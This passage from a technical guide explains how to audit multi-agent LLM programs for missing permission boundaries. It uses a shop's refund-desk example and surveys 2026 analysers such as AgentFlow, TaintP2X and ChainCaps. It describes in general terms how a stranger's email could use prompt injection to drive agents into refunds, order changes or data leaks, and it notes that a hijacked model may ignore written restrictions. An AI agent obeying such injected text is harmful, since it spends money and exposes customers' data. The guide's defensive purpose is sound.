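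These rates apply only to the servers tested. The researchers began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, then removed duplicates, invalid cases and servers they couldn't test. The 96.6% figure therefore doesn't cover OAuth servers without dynamic registration. The study dates from May 2026, before the July specification.

Of the 119 servers, 81 obtained access to another service on the user's behalf. The researchers found faults specific to this second step in 18 of those 81 (22%). An auditor who checks only the connection from the agent to the server would miss these faults.

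If the refund desk's mail server accepts requests without a credential, a stranger could call it directly and send mail without the employee's approval, because that approval is a setting in the shop's program. The auditor needs to find out whether the server requires a credential and record the answer on the edge from approval to `send_email`.

### What to record on each edge

A handoff within one process needs only a short record because no credential passes and nothing checks the request. Most of the details belong on the edges to tools, because the tools present the credentials. This table covers the edge from Billing to `issue_refund`.

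| Fact | Where to find it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Way of passing authority | Tool code or server settings | Service credential |
| Credential | Environment variables and deployment manifests | The shop's payment key |
| Permissions | Token scopes, cloud roles or database grants | refund.create |
| Limits on orders or amounts | Payment service's settings | Unknown |
| Expiry and revocation | Token contents or key settings | Unknown |
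| User identity the service receives | Outgoing request | None |
| Check outside the model | Tool code, gateway or service | None beyond a valid key |

An auditor can decode many access tokens and read their scope, intended service and expiry time. Others are opaque strings, and the auditor has to ask the authorisation server what they allow. In both cases the scope is an upper limit, because the service may also check the user's own rights. For example, a payment service can reject a refund request that carries a `refund.create` token if the employee isn't allowed to issue refunds.

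Cloud roles need more care because permissions can come from several places. The deployment manifest names the account the program runs under, but that account may inherit permissions from a group or project. The account may also have the right to take on another role. The auditor should add that right to the graph as a delegation edge, even though it appears in no agent framework.

Database grants settle what `query_orders` can do, since the tool accepts any SQL. If the shop uses PostgreSQL and the tool logs in as `orders_app`, this query lists the tables in which that role can update any column:

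```sql
SELECT schemaname, tablename
FROM pg_tables
WHERE has_table_privilege('orders_app',
        format('%I.%I', schemaname, tablename), 'UPDATE');
```

The query includes permissions that the role inherits from other roles, which a list of the role's direct grants would leave out. The auditor should repeat the query for reading, inserting and deleting. Stored functions need a separate check, because some run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

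Some values will stay unknown, particularly when another company runs the service. An auditor who can't see the payment service's settings should assume that the shop's key can refund any order in full until there is evidence of a lower limit.

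## Checking delegation chains for missing permission boundaries

Once every edge to a tool has a recorded credential and set of permissions, an auditor can work out what a stranger's email could make the refund desk do. The auditor collects the permissions an agent can reach, finds those that no guard protects, subtracts the ones the request needs, and checks whether any hop adds to the authority that came with the request. These four calculations need only graph search and set operations, so a short script can repeat them for every agent in a program.

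The refund desk's figures are an illustration, and they assume that each tool uses its own credential, whoever started the request.

### Adding up what an agent can reach

An agent's reachable authority is every permission whose effect it can cause, directly or through the components it can call. To calculate it, an auditor starts at the agent, follows the control edges forward and combines the permissions of every tool the search finds:

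> R(a) = the union of P(t) for every tool t that agent a can reach in the control graph

The Intake agent has one permission of its own, mail.read. Its handoff to Billing adds orders.read, orders.write and refund.create, and Billing's handoff to Notify adds mail.send. Intake can therefore reach five permissions, but a review of its own credentials would show only mail.read.

The count includes permissions that the model may never use. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an evaluation should cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour that testers observe. A test case in *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks among a company's agents, shows why. An employee assistant can look up only a public directory, but it can ask a specialist agent that reads full records, even though the person asking is entitled only to the public fields.

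The specialist's model may refuse to share the rest, but no access rule requires it to, so a static audit has to count the full record as reachable. A rule inside the tool that withheld the private fields would shrink P(t) and, with it, the assistant's reachable authority.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a similar design-time measure, effective autonomy, which includes the actions of every agent that a given agent can influence. The paper's graph is broader than a control graph because it has an edge wherever one agent can write to a resource that another reads. It also treats direct communication as two-way, because a reply can carry instructions back to the sender. The organisation sets a threshold to remove edges with little potential impact.

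With the threshold at zero, all three agents in the refund desk would reach all five permissions, so the measure would no longer distinguish Intake from Notify. Two-way edges make more sense for a manager agent that uses specialists as tools, because the specialists return their answers to it. Parisel describes his measure as exposure, not evidence that an agent will take a particular path, and the same caution applies to R(a).

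### Deleting the guards

A guard protects a tool only if every path to the tool passes through it. To test this, the auditor deletes the guard nodes and searches again:

> U(a) = the union of P(t) for every tool t that agent a can reach in the control graph without its guard nodes

In the refund desk, deleting the approval node cuts off `send_email`. Intake still reaches the other three tools, so U(Intake) contains four permissions: mail.read, orders.read, orders.write and refund.create. If two tools offered the same permission and only one had a guard, the permission would correctly stay in U(a), because an attacker could use the unguarded tool.

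*Agentproof* checks workflow graphs for missing human review without running the workflows. It labels each node as one of eight kinds, including tool, model, router and human. Its `HumanGateCov` check takes a list of sensitive tools, removes the human nodes and searches from the workflow's entry point. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path to that tool skips human review. If it doesn't, every path from the entry point to a sensitive tool goes through a human node.

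This check is optional, and the standard version tests only whether the workflow has a human node anywhere. A workflow like the refund desk would pass because an employee approves outgoing mail, even though nobody approves refunds. An auditor should use `HumanGateCov` and list the privileged tools.

The tool's other five structural checks look for exits that the workflow can't reach, steps from which it can never finish, dead ends, routers with unconditional edges, and tool nodes that declare no tools. These are mostly reliability faults, though a dead end can matter for security if it comes just before an approval step.

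The researchers tested all six checks on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five workflows had structural defects and ten had no human node. Not all ten are authorisation gaps. The researchers report one false positive and a precision of 0.75 for the human-node check, which implies three clear faults. The remaining six must be what they call arguable cases, which their precision formula leaves out. The test shows that the checks can find known faults, but it doesn't measure how often real workflows have them. The checks are fast enough to be practical, taking about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

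*Agentproof* also checks rules about the order of events, both on the graph and during a run. One sample rule for software deployment is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which the paper defines to mean that an approval must follow each deployment before the next one happens. A program can therefore deploy before it gets approval, and a single deployment that nobody ever approves doesn't break the rule. A refund rule in the same form would let a program pay a refund before anyone reviewed it.

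### Subtracting what the request needs

Reaching a permission isn't a fault in itself, since the shop built Billing to issue refunds. The question is whether a particular request needs it:

> Excess: E(a, q) = R(a) − N(q)
>
> Unguarded excess: X(a, q) = U(a) − N(q)

N(q) is the set of permissions that request q needs. A question about a delivery date needs mail.read, orders.read and mail.send. Intake reaches these three and two more, orders.write and refund.create, which are the excess. Neither has a guard, so both are in the unguarded excess, which an auditor should investigate first.

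The auditor should run this calculation separately for each kind of request. A refund request needs refund.create but not orders.write, and a change of address needs the reverse. If the auditor combined all three kinds of request into one list of needs, the list would contain all five permissions and the excess would be empty.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, give a more exact definition of excess for agent skills. In simplified notation, an action a is over-privileged for a user's request p when

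> sensitive(a) and (not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data outside, running commands and making lasting changes. Under this definition, N(q) should contain only permissions that the request authorises and that are needed to fulfil it. For example, an agent might need to issue a refund to satisfy an angry customer, but a stranger can't authorise that refund by email.

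SkillScope starts with static analysis, building a graph of a skill's instructions and code and picking out suspicious actions. It then generates requests that should lead to those actions and runs the skill twice for each request, once with the action and once without it. A language model judges whether the task still succeeded, and another judgement determines whether the request authorised the action.

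On 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope had an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, of 94.5%. The score fell to 79.2% when a model's judgement of the static evidence replaced the runs. The difference roughly indicates how much accuracy an auditor may lose by estimating what a skill needs without running it.

Wu and colleagues analysed 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found over-privileged actions in 6,590, or about 10%. Their manual review supported about 94% of the findings they sampled. The 10% includes carelessly designed skills as well as malicious ones, and it does not measure delegation between agents.

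An analyser can sometimes determine automatically which permissions ordinary code needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares the permissions that serverless applications (functions that a cloud provider runs on demand) have with those their source code requires. The same method could show that `read_mail` never deletes a message. It couldn't show that answering a delivery question doesn't require issuing a refund, because that depends on the shop's business, not on the code.

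Someone who knows the work therefore has to write N(q). A language model could produce a draft, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and included unused or sensitive ones. Leaving out a needed permission wastes time because it makes a legitimate permission look excessive, but including an unnecessary one hides a real fault, so the reviewer should check for unnecessary permissions first.

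### Testing each hop

The excess shows which permissions are a problem but not where a check is missing. To find the place, the auditor follows the request's authority along the chain. Let g₀ be the authority granted for the request and gᵢ the authority that remains after hop i. Two conditions should hold at every hop:

> gᵢ₊₁ ⊆ gᵢ
>
> every permission that a tool uses after hop i is in gᵢ

The first condition is the attenuation that Dantuluri and Sundi require. The second is necessary because a program can narrow a token correctly at every handoff while its tools use their own keys instead.

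The refund desk passes no grant along its delegation chain, so the auditor has to supply the grant it should have passed. For a delivery question, that grant, g₀, is mail.read, orders.read and mail.send. It covers Intake's tool, which uses only mail.read, and Notify's tool, which uses mail.send. Billing's two tools can use orders.write and refund.create, which are not in g₀, so the missing boundary is between Intake and those tools.

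Comparing Billing's permissions with those of Intake's own tools would also flag orders.read, which the request needs.

A script also needs a way to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that attenuation requires such an ordering, and leaves the general ordering to each field of use. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, use a simple one in which each permission has an operation and a scope:

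> (op₁, s₁) is no broader than (op₂, s₂) if op₁ = op₂ and s₁ ⊆ s₂

Under this rule, a refund of up to $40 on order 1042 is narrower than a refund of any amount on any order. A script that compared only permission names would find refund.create on both sides of a handoff and miss that the permission had widened from one order to all orders.

Grants can have other limits. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a run-time system, the user's grant limits purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and the number of further delegations. A handoff may narrow these limits but not widen them, so an auditor has to compare each one separately.

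Delegation can also branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. Suppose an agent used by the shop's employees can hand off to Billing as well. An employee's request might properly carry refund.create. If the program kept one combined grant for Billing, a stranger's request could use the employee's authority. The auditor should therefore test each path with its own grant and check that the program keeps the grants separate.

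### The refund desk before and after a repair

The script below calculates the reachable authority, the part without a guard and the unguarded excess for a delivery question:

```python
edges = {
    "Intake":       ["read_mail", "Billing"],
    "Billing":      ["query_orders", "issue_refund", "Notify"],
    "Notify":       ["approve_mail"],
    "approve_mail": ["send_email"],
}
permissions = {
    "read_mail":    {"mail.read"},
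    "query_orders": {"orders.read", "orders.write"},
    "issue_refund": {"refund.create"},
    "send_email":   {"mail.send"},
}
needs = {"mail.read", "orders.read", "mail.send"}

def authority(start, deleted=()):
    seen, todo, found = set(), [start], set()
    while todo:
        node = todo.pop()
        if node in seen or node in deleted:
            continue
        seen.add(node)
        found |= permissions.get(node, set())
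        todo += edges.get(node, [])
    return found

R = authority("Intake")                    # 5 permissions
U = authority("Intake", {"approve_mail"})  # 4 permissions
X = U - needs                              # orders.write, refund.create
```

Now suppose an administrator gives `query_orders` a read-only database role, and a developer requires an employee's approval for every refund.

| Intake's authority | Before | After |
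|---|---|---|
| Permissions it holds itself | 1 | 1 |
| Permissions it can reach | 5 | 4 |
| Reachable without a guard | 4 | 2 |
| Excess for a delivery question | 2 | 1 |
| Unguarded excess | 2 | 0 |

The read-only role removes orders.write. Intake can still reach refund.create, so one excess permission remains, but an employee must now approve its use.

A narrow token could block both permissions without either change. If the token for a delivery question contained only mail.read, orders.read and mail.send, and every tool enforced it, the request could use only those three permissions:

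> R(Intake) ∩ g₀ = {mail.read, orders.read, mail.send}

The tools must enforce the token. If `issue_refund` kept using the shop's payment key, the token would block order changes but not refunds, and the unguarded excess would still contain `refund.create`.

### Guards that distort the result

The way an auditor draws a guard can change the figures. If refunds and outgoing mail share one approval node, the graph contains a false path from Notify to `issue_refund`, which raises Notify's reachable authority from one permission to two. The graph also shows Billing sending mail without going through Notify.

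These false paths add to the reachable authority and the excess, but not to the unguarded part, because deleting the approval node also removes them. An auditor wastes time checking them, but they don't cause the analysis to miss a fault.

A guard that checks the wrong thing is more dangerous. Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve the handoff from Intake to Billing but not the refund itself. The employee gives approval before Billing has chosen an order or an amount, and may not know that a refund will follow. Yet this design looks better than the earlier repair, which left two unguarded permissions. When the auditor deletes the approval node, Intake can reach only `read_mail`, so its unguarded authority falls from four permissions to one.

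*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a confirmation describe the effect outside the program, such as an email's recipients and attachment. For a refund, an employee would need to see the order, the amount and the account that will receive the money.

Automatic checks can also be too weak. A rule that allows refunds up to $10,000 would block almost none in a shop whose typical order costs $60. Static analysis can find rules that conflict or never apply, according to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), but it can't determine whether a valid policy does what the organisation intended.

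An auditor therefore has to read each guard before deleting its node. It should meet these conditions:

- It runs before the action and can stop it.
- It receives the final arguments, including the amount and the recipient.
- It blocks the action if the check fails or times out.
- The decision doesn't come from a model that has read the same untrusted text.

A guard that fails any of these should stay in the graph as an ordinary node, so that the search continues through it and counts the tool as unguarded.

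Analysers can also misidentify guards. By default, *Agentproof* identifies human review steps in LangGraph workflows by looking for the word "human" in a node's name. It would label a real approval step called `manager_signoff` as a model step and raise a false alarm. It would presumably also count a model step called `humanize_reply` as human review, which could hide an unguarded path. The researchers plan to look for LangGraph's interrupt settings instead, which are better evidence because they make the workflow pause.

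### Limits on data as it moves between tools

The four calculations cover which actions an agent can cause, but a program can also do harm by combining actions that are each permitted. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the email discloses salary information to people who aren't allowed to see it. The researchers call this permission laundering.

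ChainCaps, their system, enforces limits at run time. It is a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, and it attaches a budget to every piece of data, listing the destinations the data may still reach. When tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the new budget is

> B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the largest budget that the tool's manifest, a file describing the tool's effects, allows its output to keep. In the salary example, the spreadsheet's budget permits display on screen but not email, so the summary has the same restriction and the proxy blocks the message. Because every step is an intersection, no sequence of tools can add a destination that one of the data's sources did not permit. An operator can make an exception with a single-use signed token for a specific request.

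The ChainCaps evaluation used 82 tasks and five models, with three runs each. Without ChainCaps, 25% to 68% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, 0% to 4.8% succeeded, and the agents completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts or shell commands, whose effects the proxy couldn't fully detect. The tasks concentrate on this kind of attack, so the rates don't measure performance in ordinary business use.

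The refund desk would benefit less than these figures suggest, because the proxy covers only calls to MCP servers and `issue_refund` is a Python function inside the program. The shop would have to move the function to an MCP server before the proxy could cover it.

The shop would also have to decide what email text may influence. The proxy can't trace an output to a specific part of the model's input, so it applies the budgets of everything the model has read. If text from strangers had a budget that excluded refunds, ChainCaps would block every refund after Billing read an email, including those customers had properly requested. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in their harder legitimate tasks, where the false positive rate was 45%. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced it to 20%.

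### Withdrawing a handoff

An organisation that finds a dangerous delegation may want to withdraw it without disabling every agent involved. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose their authority when the organisation revokes an edge e in delegation graph G:

> T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents with a path from a trusted starting point, such as a user. An agent loses its authority only if every such path to it used the withdrawn edge.

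Suppose both Intake and an employees' agent can hand off to Billing. If the shop withdraws Intake's handoff, Billing and Notify still have authority through the employees' agent, so T(e) is empty. A simpler method, tree cascade, would shut down Billing and Notify because it revokes everything downstream of the edge.

The formula has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If the shop withdraws both handoffs to Billing, then Billing and Notify should lose their authority. Either withdrawal alone would affect neither agent, because the other handoff would remain, so a system that calculated the two results separately and then combined them would revoke nothing.

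VERA is a run-time design: agent frameworks produce a signed record of each delegation, which other organisations can check. Liu and colleagues tested it with 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input, 13 of which had an agent with more than one source of authority. They also replayed 1,960 single-edge withdrawals. Tree cascade revoked the right set of agents in 35.7% of cases. A method that followed the chain only within one organisation was right in 49.0%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the effect crossed into another organisation.

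VERA was right every time, as expected, because its formula defines the right answer. The more useful findings are that the simpler methods often fail on these workflows and that the signed records withstood attempts to forge or omit evidence. The workflows were controlled tests, and the design doesn't cover how quickly agents learn of a withdrawal. It also assumes that one surviving path is enough, which would be wrong for an action that needs two people's consent.

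The formula also works on a static graph. Before deleting a handoff from the source code, a developer can calculate which agents would lose their only route. The calculation should run once for each permission, because the employees' agent might have permission to ask Billing for order details but not for refunds.

### Choosing a remedy

There are usually several ways to repair an unguarded path. The table shows how each repair, applied alone, affects a delivery question that starts at Intake.

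| Repair | Reachable | Without a guard | Unguarded excess | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | orders.write, refund.create | A stranger's email may change orders or trigger refunds |
| Make the database role read-only | 4 | 3 | refund.create | Employees have to change orders another way |
| Require approval for refunds | 5 | 3 | orders.write | Employees' time, and approval fatigue |
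| Split Billing and give delivery questions a read-only agent | 3 | 2 | none | Another agent and login to maintain |
| Limit the token to the request | 3 | 2 | none | Every tool has to enforce it, and mixed requests may fail |

**Removing a permission** is the best repair when no request needs it. It requires no further decisions, and it works even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. If some requests do need the permission, removing it can block legitimate tasks. When Wu and colleagues removed the over-privileged actions they had found in skills, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%) could still be completed. At the refund desk, a read-only role would stop Billing from correcting addresses, so the shop should check whether Billing ever corrects them.

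SkillScope instead leaves the action in the skill and adds a condition, such as sending a report only if the user asked for it. With these conditions, agents could complete all 249 tasks, and the number of over-privileged actions in the tests fell from 472 to 54. But many of the conditions are sentences in the skill's instructions, so they work only if the agent's model follows them. Some of the 54 remaining actions occurred because the agent missed the restriction. A hijacked model could also ignore it, so these written conditions reduce accidents but aren't a permission boundary.

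**Splitting an agent** suits a program whose requests need very different permissions. Intake could hand delivery questions to a new Lookup agent with a read-only order tool, while a Refunds agent would accept work only from employees. The shop would have to maintain another prompt and database login, and customers who wanted refunds would have to wait for an employee to start the case.

The split has to be complete. If Lookup could hand off to Refunds, Intake could reach `refund.create` again through it. If Lookup used the old `query_orders` with its write permission, a stranger's email could still cause it to change orders. The two agents would also need separate sessions, because shared notes could carry a stranger's text to Refunds.

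**Adding a guard** keeps the permission available and is often the quickest change, but human approval doesn't scale well. Suppose the shop gets 200 emails a day and one in ten leads to a refund. Employees already approve 200 replies, so approving refunds adds 20 decisions. Requiring approval for every order lookup as well would raise the total to 420, or seven hours of work at a minute each. People who approve hundreds of routine requests tend to stop reading them, so they could approve a planted refund. *Trust Is Not a Score* makes the related point that permission rules can allow an action even when the amount of work exceeds the review capacity assumed in the policy.

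Ordinary code can do most of this checking. Before each refund, it could confirm that the order belongs to a verified customer, that the amount is no more than the customer paid and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. Employees would then review only the refunds that fail a check. However, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and a rule that is too strict will block honest customers.

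**Narrowing a token** fits permissions most closely to each request, but it requires the payment service to accept limited tokens, which the shop may not control. Ordinary code also has to choose the limits, rather than a model that has read the email. A message that asks about both a delivery and a refund would need a wider token, or the refund request would fail.

Poorly chosen limits can both miss attacks and block legitimate tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with manifests of varying quality. Expert manifests blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task, while naive ones blocked only 27.3% of the attacks and allowed only half of the legitimate tasks. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of the attacks and allowed all the legitimate tasks, so modest guidance provided most of the benefit of expert manifests.

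For the refund desk, the read-only role and a coded refund check are probably the best place to start, provided that Billing doesn't need to change orders. The shop can add both without replacing the payment service's credentials, and together they leave no unneeded permission unguarded when the agents handle a delivery question. Limited tokens would be worth the extra work if the shop later connected agents from other companies, whose internal checks it couldn't inspect.

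## Tracing untrusted input to privileged tools

Excess authority matters most where a stranger can influence how an agent uses it. Intake has two permissions it doesn't need, `orders.write` and `refund.create`. Anyone can email the shop, so somebody who wants a refund can keep rewording their message until it works. If only employees could write to Intake, these permissions would mostly lead to accidents, such as a refund on the wrong order. An auditor with limited time should start with the excess permissions that outside text can reach.

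An attacker needs no access to the program itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that loop endlessly, assumes an attacker who can't change the code or settings but can supply documents, web addresses, issue reports and tickets. Attackers may not need much skill either. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and Backes, 2026) found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones, and that real applications were more vulnerable than the ones used in research.

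### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

Taint analysis is data-flow analysis applied to security. The analyser marks untrusted data as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it can reach a sensitive operation. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists earlier research on such flows in web applications, operating systems and device firmware, so the method is well established outside agents. It uses three terms:

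- A **source** is a place where untrusted data enters, such as the result of `read_mail`.
- A **sink** is an operation whose arguments an attacker would like to control, such as `issue_refund`.
- A **sanitiser** is code between them that rejects or rewrites data to make it safe for the sink.

A sanitiser that protects one sink may be useless for another. If the program checks that an order number is a whole number, an attacker can't use that field to insert a command into a database query, but can still enter somebody else's order number.

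Some sanitisers don't protect the sink they were written for. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, describes two. An add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI checked Python code written by a model against a list of forbidden functions before running it, but the list was incomplete, so the code could still write files. The checking function was called `sanitize_code`, so an analyser that trusted names would have marked the flow from the model to code execution as safe. A coding assistant called gpt-engineer tried to confine the model's edits to one folder by putting the folder's path in front of each file name. It didn't resolve the combined path, so a file name from the model could point outside the folder.

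Auditors also tend to miss sources. The refund desk's email is an obvious source, but the order database may also contain text that customers typed at checkout, such as delivery notes, which `query_orders` returns to Billing. A tool can be a source as well. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al.) analyses a threat in which one of an agent's tools harvests or pollutes the other tools' data, so an auditor should treat results from an unverified tool server as untrusted.

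### What to assume about the model

Taint analysis also has to follow data through the language model, where ordinary data-flow tracking fails. Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps*, name the model's opacity as a key challenge. The analysis designer has to assume which of the model's outputs are tainted, and this choice affects the results more than any other.

A static analysis can make the broad assumption that a model can pass anything it has read to any argument of any tool it holds. Once Billing has read the email, the email's text may appear in the SQL for `query_orders` and in the order number and amount for `issue_refund`. An analysis that assumes this misses few attacks if the graph is complete, but it flags every agent that reads outside text and holds a sensitive tool, including many that no attacker could exploit in practice.

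The narrow assumption is that a flow counts only if there is evidence for it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) develops a model based on this assumption, using a taxonomy of data flow between natural language and program code. A narrower model produces fewer reports to check but misses an attack whenever the evidence is incomplete.

Some evidence is much safer than other evidence. Suppose the shop replaced the handoff from Intake to Billing with ordinary code that passed on only this record:

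```python
class Case(BaseModel):
    order_id: int
    topic: Literal["delivery", "refund", "address"]
```

The validation library would reject anything else, whatever the email contained. If Billing also had its own session, the stranger's sentences could no longer reach it, so an analyser could safely drop the flow from the email's text to the SQL. The flow to the refund's order number would remain, because the stranger could still influence which number Intake extracted.

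A reviewer's judgement that a flow is implausible is a weaker reason to rule it out than a limit enforced in code. A reviewer might decide that a model would have no reason to copy an email into a database query. That is probably right for honest emails, but an attacker tries to make the model do things it normally has no reason to do. It is sensible for a security audit to start by assuming that any untrusted input the model reads can reach any tool it can call, and to narrow that assumption only where code enforces a limit.

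### The prompt-to-tool query

AgentFlow makes the broad assumption. Its prompt-to-tool query searches the dependency graph for combinations of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool. Wang and colleagues define it in terms equivalent to these:

> P2T(P) = all triples (p, a, c) in which p is a prompt source, a is an agent, c is a sensitive tool, and
>
> p reaches a along data edges,
>
> a reaches c along control edges, and
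>
> a data edge for tool arguments leads directly from a to c

The data condition requires that the prompt can influence the agent, possibly through several other agents. The control condition requires that the framework permits the agent to trigger the tool. The argument condition limits the result to the agent that fills in the tool's arguments. In the refund desk, Intake can trigger `issue_refund` by handing off to Billing, but Billing writes the order number and the amount, so the query reports Billing.

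The refund desk's path from `read_mail` through Intake and Billing to `issue_refund` would meet all three conditions if `read_mail` counted as a source. The published query excludes `read_mail` because the source p must be a prompt, and the customer's email arrives as a tool result.

An auditor has good reason to exclude the refund desk's three prompts as sources, because the shop's own developers wrote them and strangers can't edit them. Every agent has a prompt that leads directly to it, so if all prompts counted as sources, the data condition would hold for every agent and rule nothing out.

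The query also reports guarded tools, because a path through a guard still satisfies the control condition. For example, Notify reaches `send_email` through the approval node. To correct this, the auditor can delete the adequate guards before running the query, as when calculating unguarded authority.

The table shows what these choices do to the refund desk's results, with `query_orders`, `issue_refund` and `send_email` as the sensitive tools.

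| Sources | Guards | Triples reported | Tools involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three prompts | Kept | 7 | All three |
| Only prompts that strangers can edit | Kept | 0 | None |
| Result of `read_mail` | Kept | 3 | All three |
| Result of `read_mail` | Deleted | 2 | `query_orders` and `issue_refund` |

The seven triples in the top row involve only three tools because the query reports each tool once for every prompt that can affect it. Intake's prompt influences Billing and Notify through the handoffs.

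The version in the bottom row is the one to use:

> P2T′(P) = all triples (s, a, c) in which s is any untrusted source, s reaches a along data edges, a reaches c along control edges after deletion of the adequate guards, and an argument edge leads from a to c

In a large repository, the query can report abandoned agents that still have a dangerous tool, because it doesn't check that anything ever starts agent a. Also requiring a control path from the program's entry point to agent a removes these reports, but an auditor should first check that the graph contains every handoff.

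AgentFlow's software probably treats only some prompts as sources. The researchers' manual check of its reports also covered 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and the query would have reported most such agents if every prompt were a source. The published formula doesn't define the set of prompt sources, so anyone who reimplements it has to do so.

### What the query found in public code

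Wang and colleagues ran the query on all 5,399 projects in their collection. It flagged 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 findings in total, or about 18 per flagged project. The refund desk example shows how a few tools could produce that many. The number of flagged projects is a better guide to how common the problem is than the number of findings, although some projects were flagged in error.

Most of the reported projects use LangChain or LangGraph, but so do most of the projects in the collection. The frameworks compare differently when measured by the share of each one's projects that were reported. The last column gives the number of data-flow constructs for which AgentFlow has rules.

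| Framework | Projects | Projects reported | Share | Data-flow constructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 3 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 12 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 7 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 6 |

The two frameworks with the lowest shares also have the fewest data-flow rules. CrewAI programs may be safer, but AgentFlow may also miss more of their flows. The table therefore doesn't justify choosing one framework over another, and a clean result for a LangGraph or CrewAI program deserves more suspicion than a clean result for one built on the OpenAI Agents SDK.

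Of the 238 projects, 129 could send data outside the program, 74 could access files, 42 could run SQL queries and 41 could execute commands or code. These groups overlap because 42 projects had more than one of these side effects. Ten projects could both access files and send data outside the program, which is what an attacker would need to steal a document.

None of the four groups covers payments, so an analyser might classify `issue_refund` as external sending, because it contacts a payment service, or might not recognise it as sensitive at all. The auditor should add the organisation's own privileged operations to the list of sinks before running the query.

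### Model output in ordinary code

Many programs call a model without an agent framework and use the reply in their own code:

```python
reply = client.responses.create(model="...", input=email_text)
database.execute(reply.output_text)
```

This case has no agent or tool list, so AgentFlow's rules for agents and tools don't match anything. TaintP2X, the analyser by He and colleagues, covers this case by treating the model's reply as the taint source. The flaw it looks for is listed as CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output.

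TaintP2X starts with 97 known functions that return a model's output, from model providers and from libraries that wrap them. Developers often write their own wrappers, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds these to the list. Pysa, a conventional analyser, then traces the data forward from these sources and backward from 236 sinks, and keeps the paths that meet. Finally, a language model reviews each path and discards those whose prompt is fixed text, since no outsider can influence the reply, and those with a sanitiser it considers effective.

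The researchers tested TaintP2X on 35 known vulnerabilities and found 27. LLMSmith, which combines static analysis with testing, found 17, and AgentFuzz, a testing tool from Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, found seven. Those totals exaggerate the difference in accuracy, because the older tools couldn't analyse all 35. Of the 22 that LLMSmith could analyse, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith 17. Of the 12 that AgentFuzz could analyse, TaintP2X found ten and AgentFuzz seven. TaintP2X's main advantages are that it handles more kinds of vulnerability and doesn't have to run the application.

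A larger test covered 4,772 popular GitHub repositories. He and colleagues report 101 paths in 75 of them, and 74 of those paths end in code or command execution. They submitted 40 issues to the developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. The seven confirmations are firmer evidence than the 101 paths, though an unconfirmed issue may still be real.

The same test gives figures for the cost of stricter evidence:

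| Version of TaintP2X | Paths reported | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, including custom wrappers | 263 | 95 | 168 |
| The same, after review by a language model | 114 | 78 | 36 |

The review removed 132 false alarms, or 79% of them, and raised the proportion of real paths from 36% to 68%. It also appears to have removed 17 of the 95 real paths, leaving 78. However, the paper reports only four misses, and neither total matches the 101 real paths reported elsewhere. Some loss is to be expected, but exactly how many real paths were lost is uncertain. The trade is reasonable for a team with hundreds of reports and little time, but if the program being analyzed can pay out money, somebody should at least skim the discarded paths.

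At the refund desk, the SDK calls the model, so TaintP2X would be most useful inside the tools. If `issue_refund` called a model to summarise the complaint and then used the summary in a database command, AgentFlow would show one ordinary tool, but TaintP2X could find the flow from the summary to the command.

### Data that leaves through a combination of tools

A program can also harm people when nobody attacks it. Suppose a customer asks for a delivery date. `query_orders` returns the whole order, including a phone number and home address, and Notify's draft includes all of it. Each tool works as designed, but the email reveals far more than the request needed. If the person asking didn't place the order, those details go to a stranger.

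Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and define it as

> D_OE = (D_trans − (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is the data the source tool returned, and D_trans is the data that reached an outside party. D_int is the data the user meant to send, and D_nec is the data the receiving tool requires. The formula resembles the calculation of excess permissions but applies to data. In the example, D_int is the delivery date, so the phone number and address are over-exposed.

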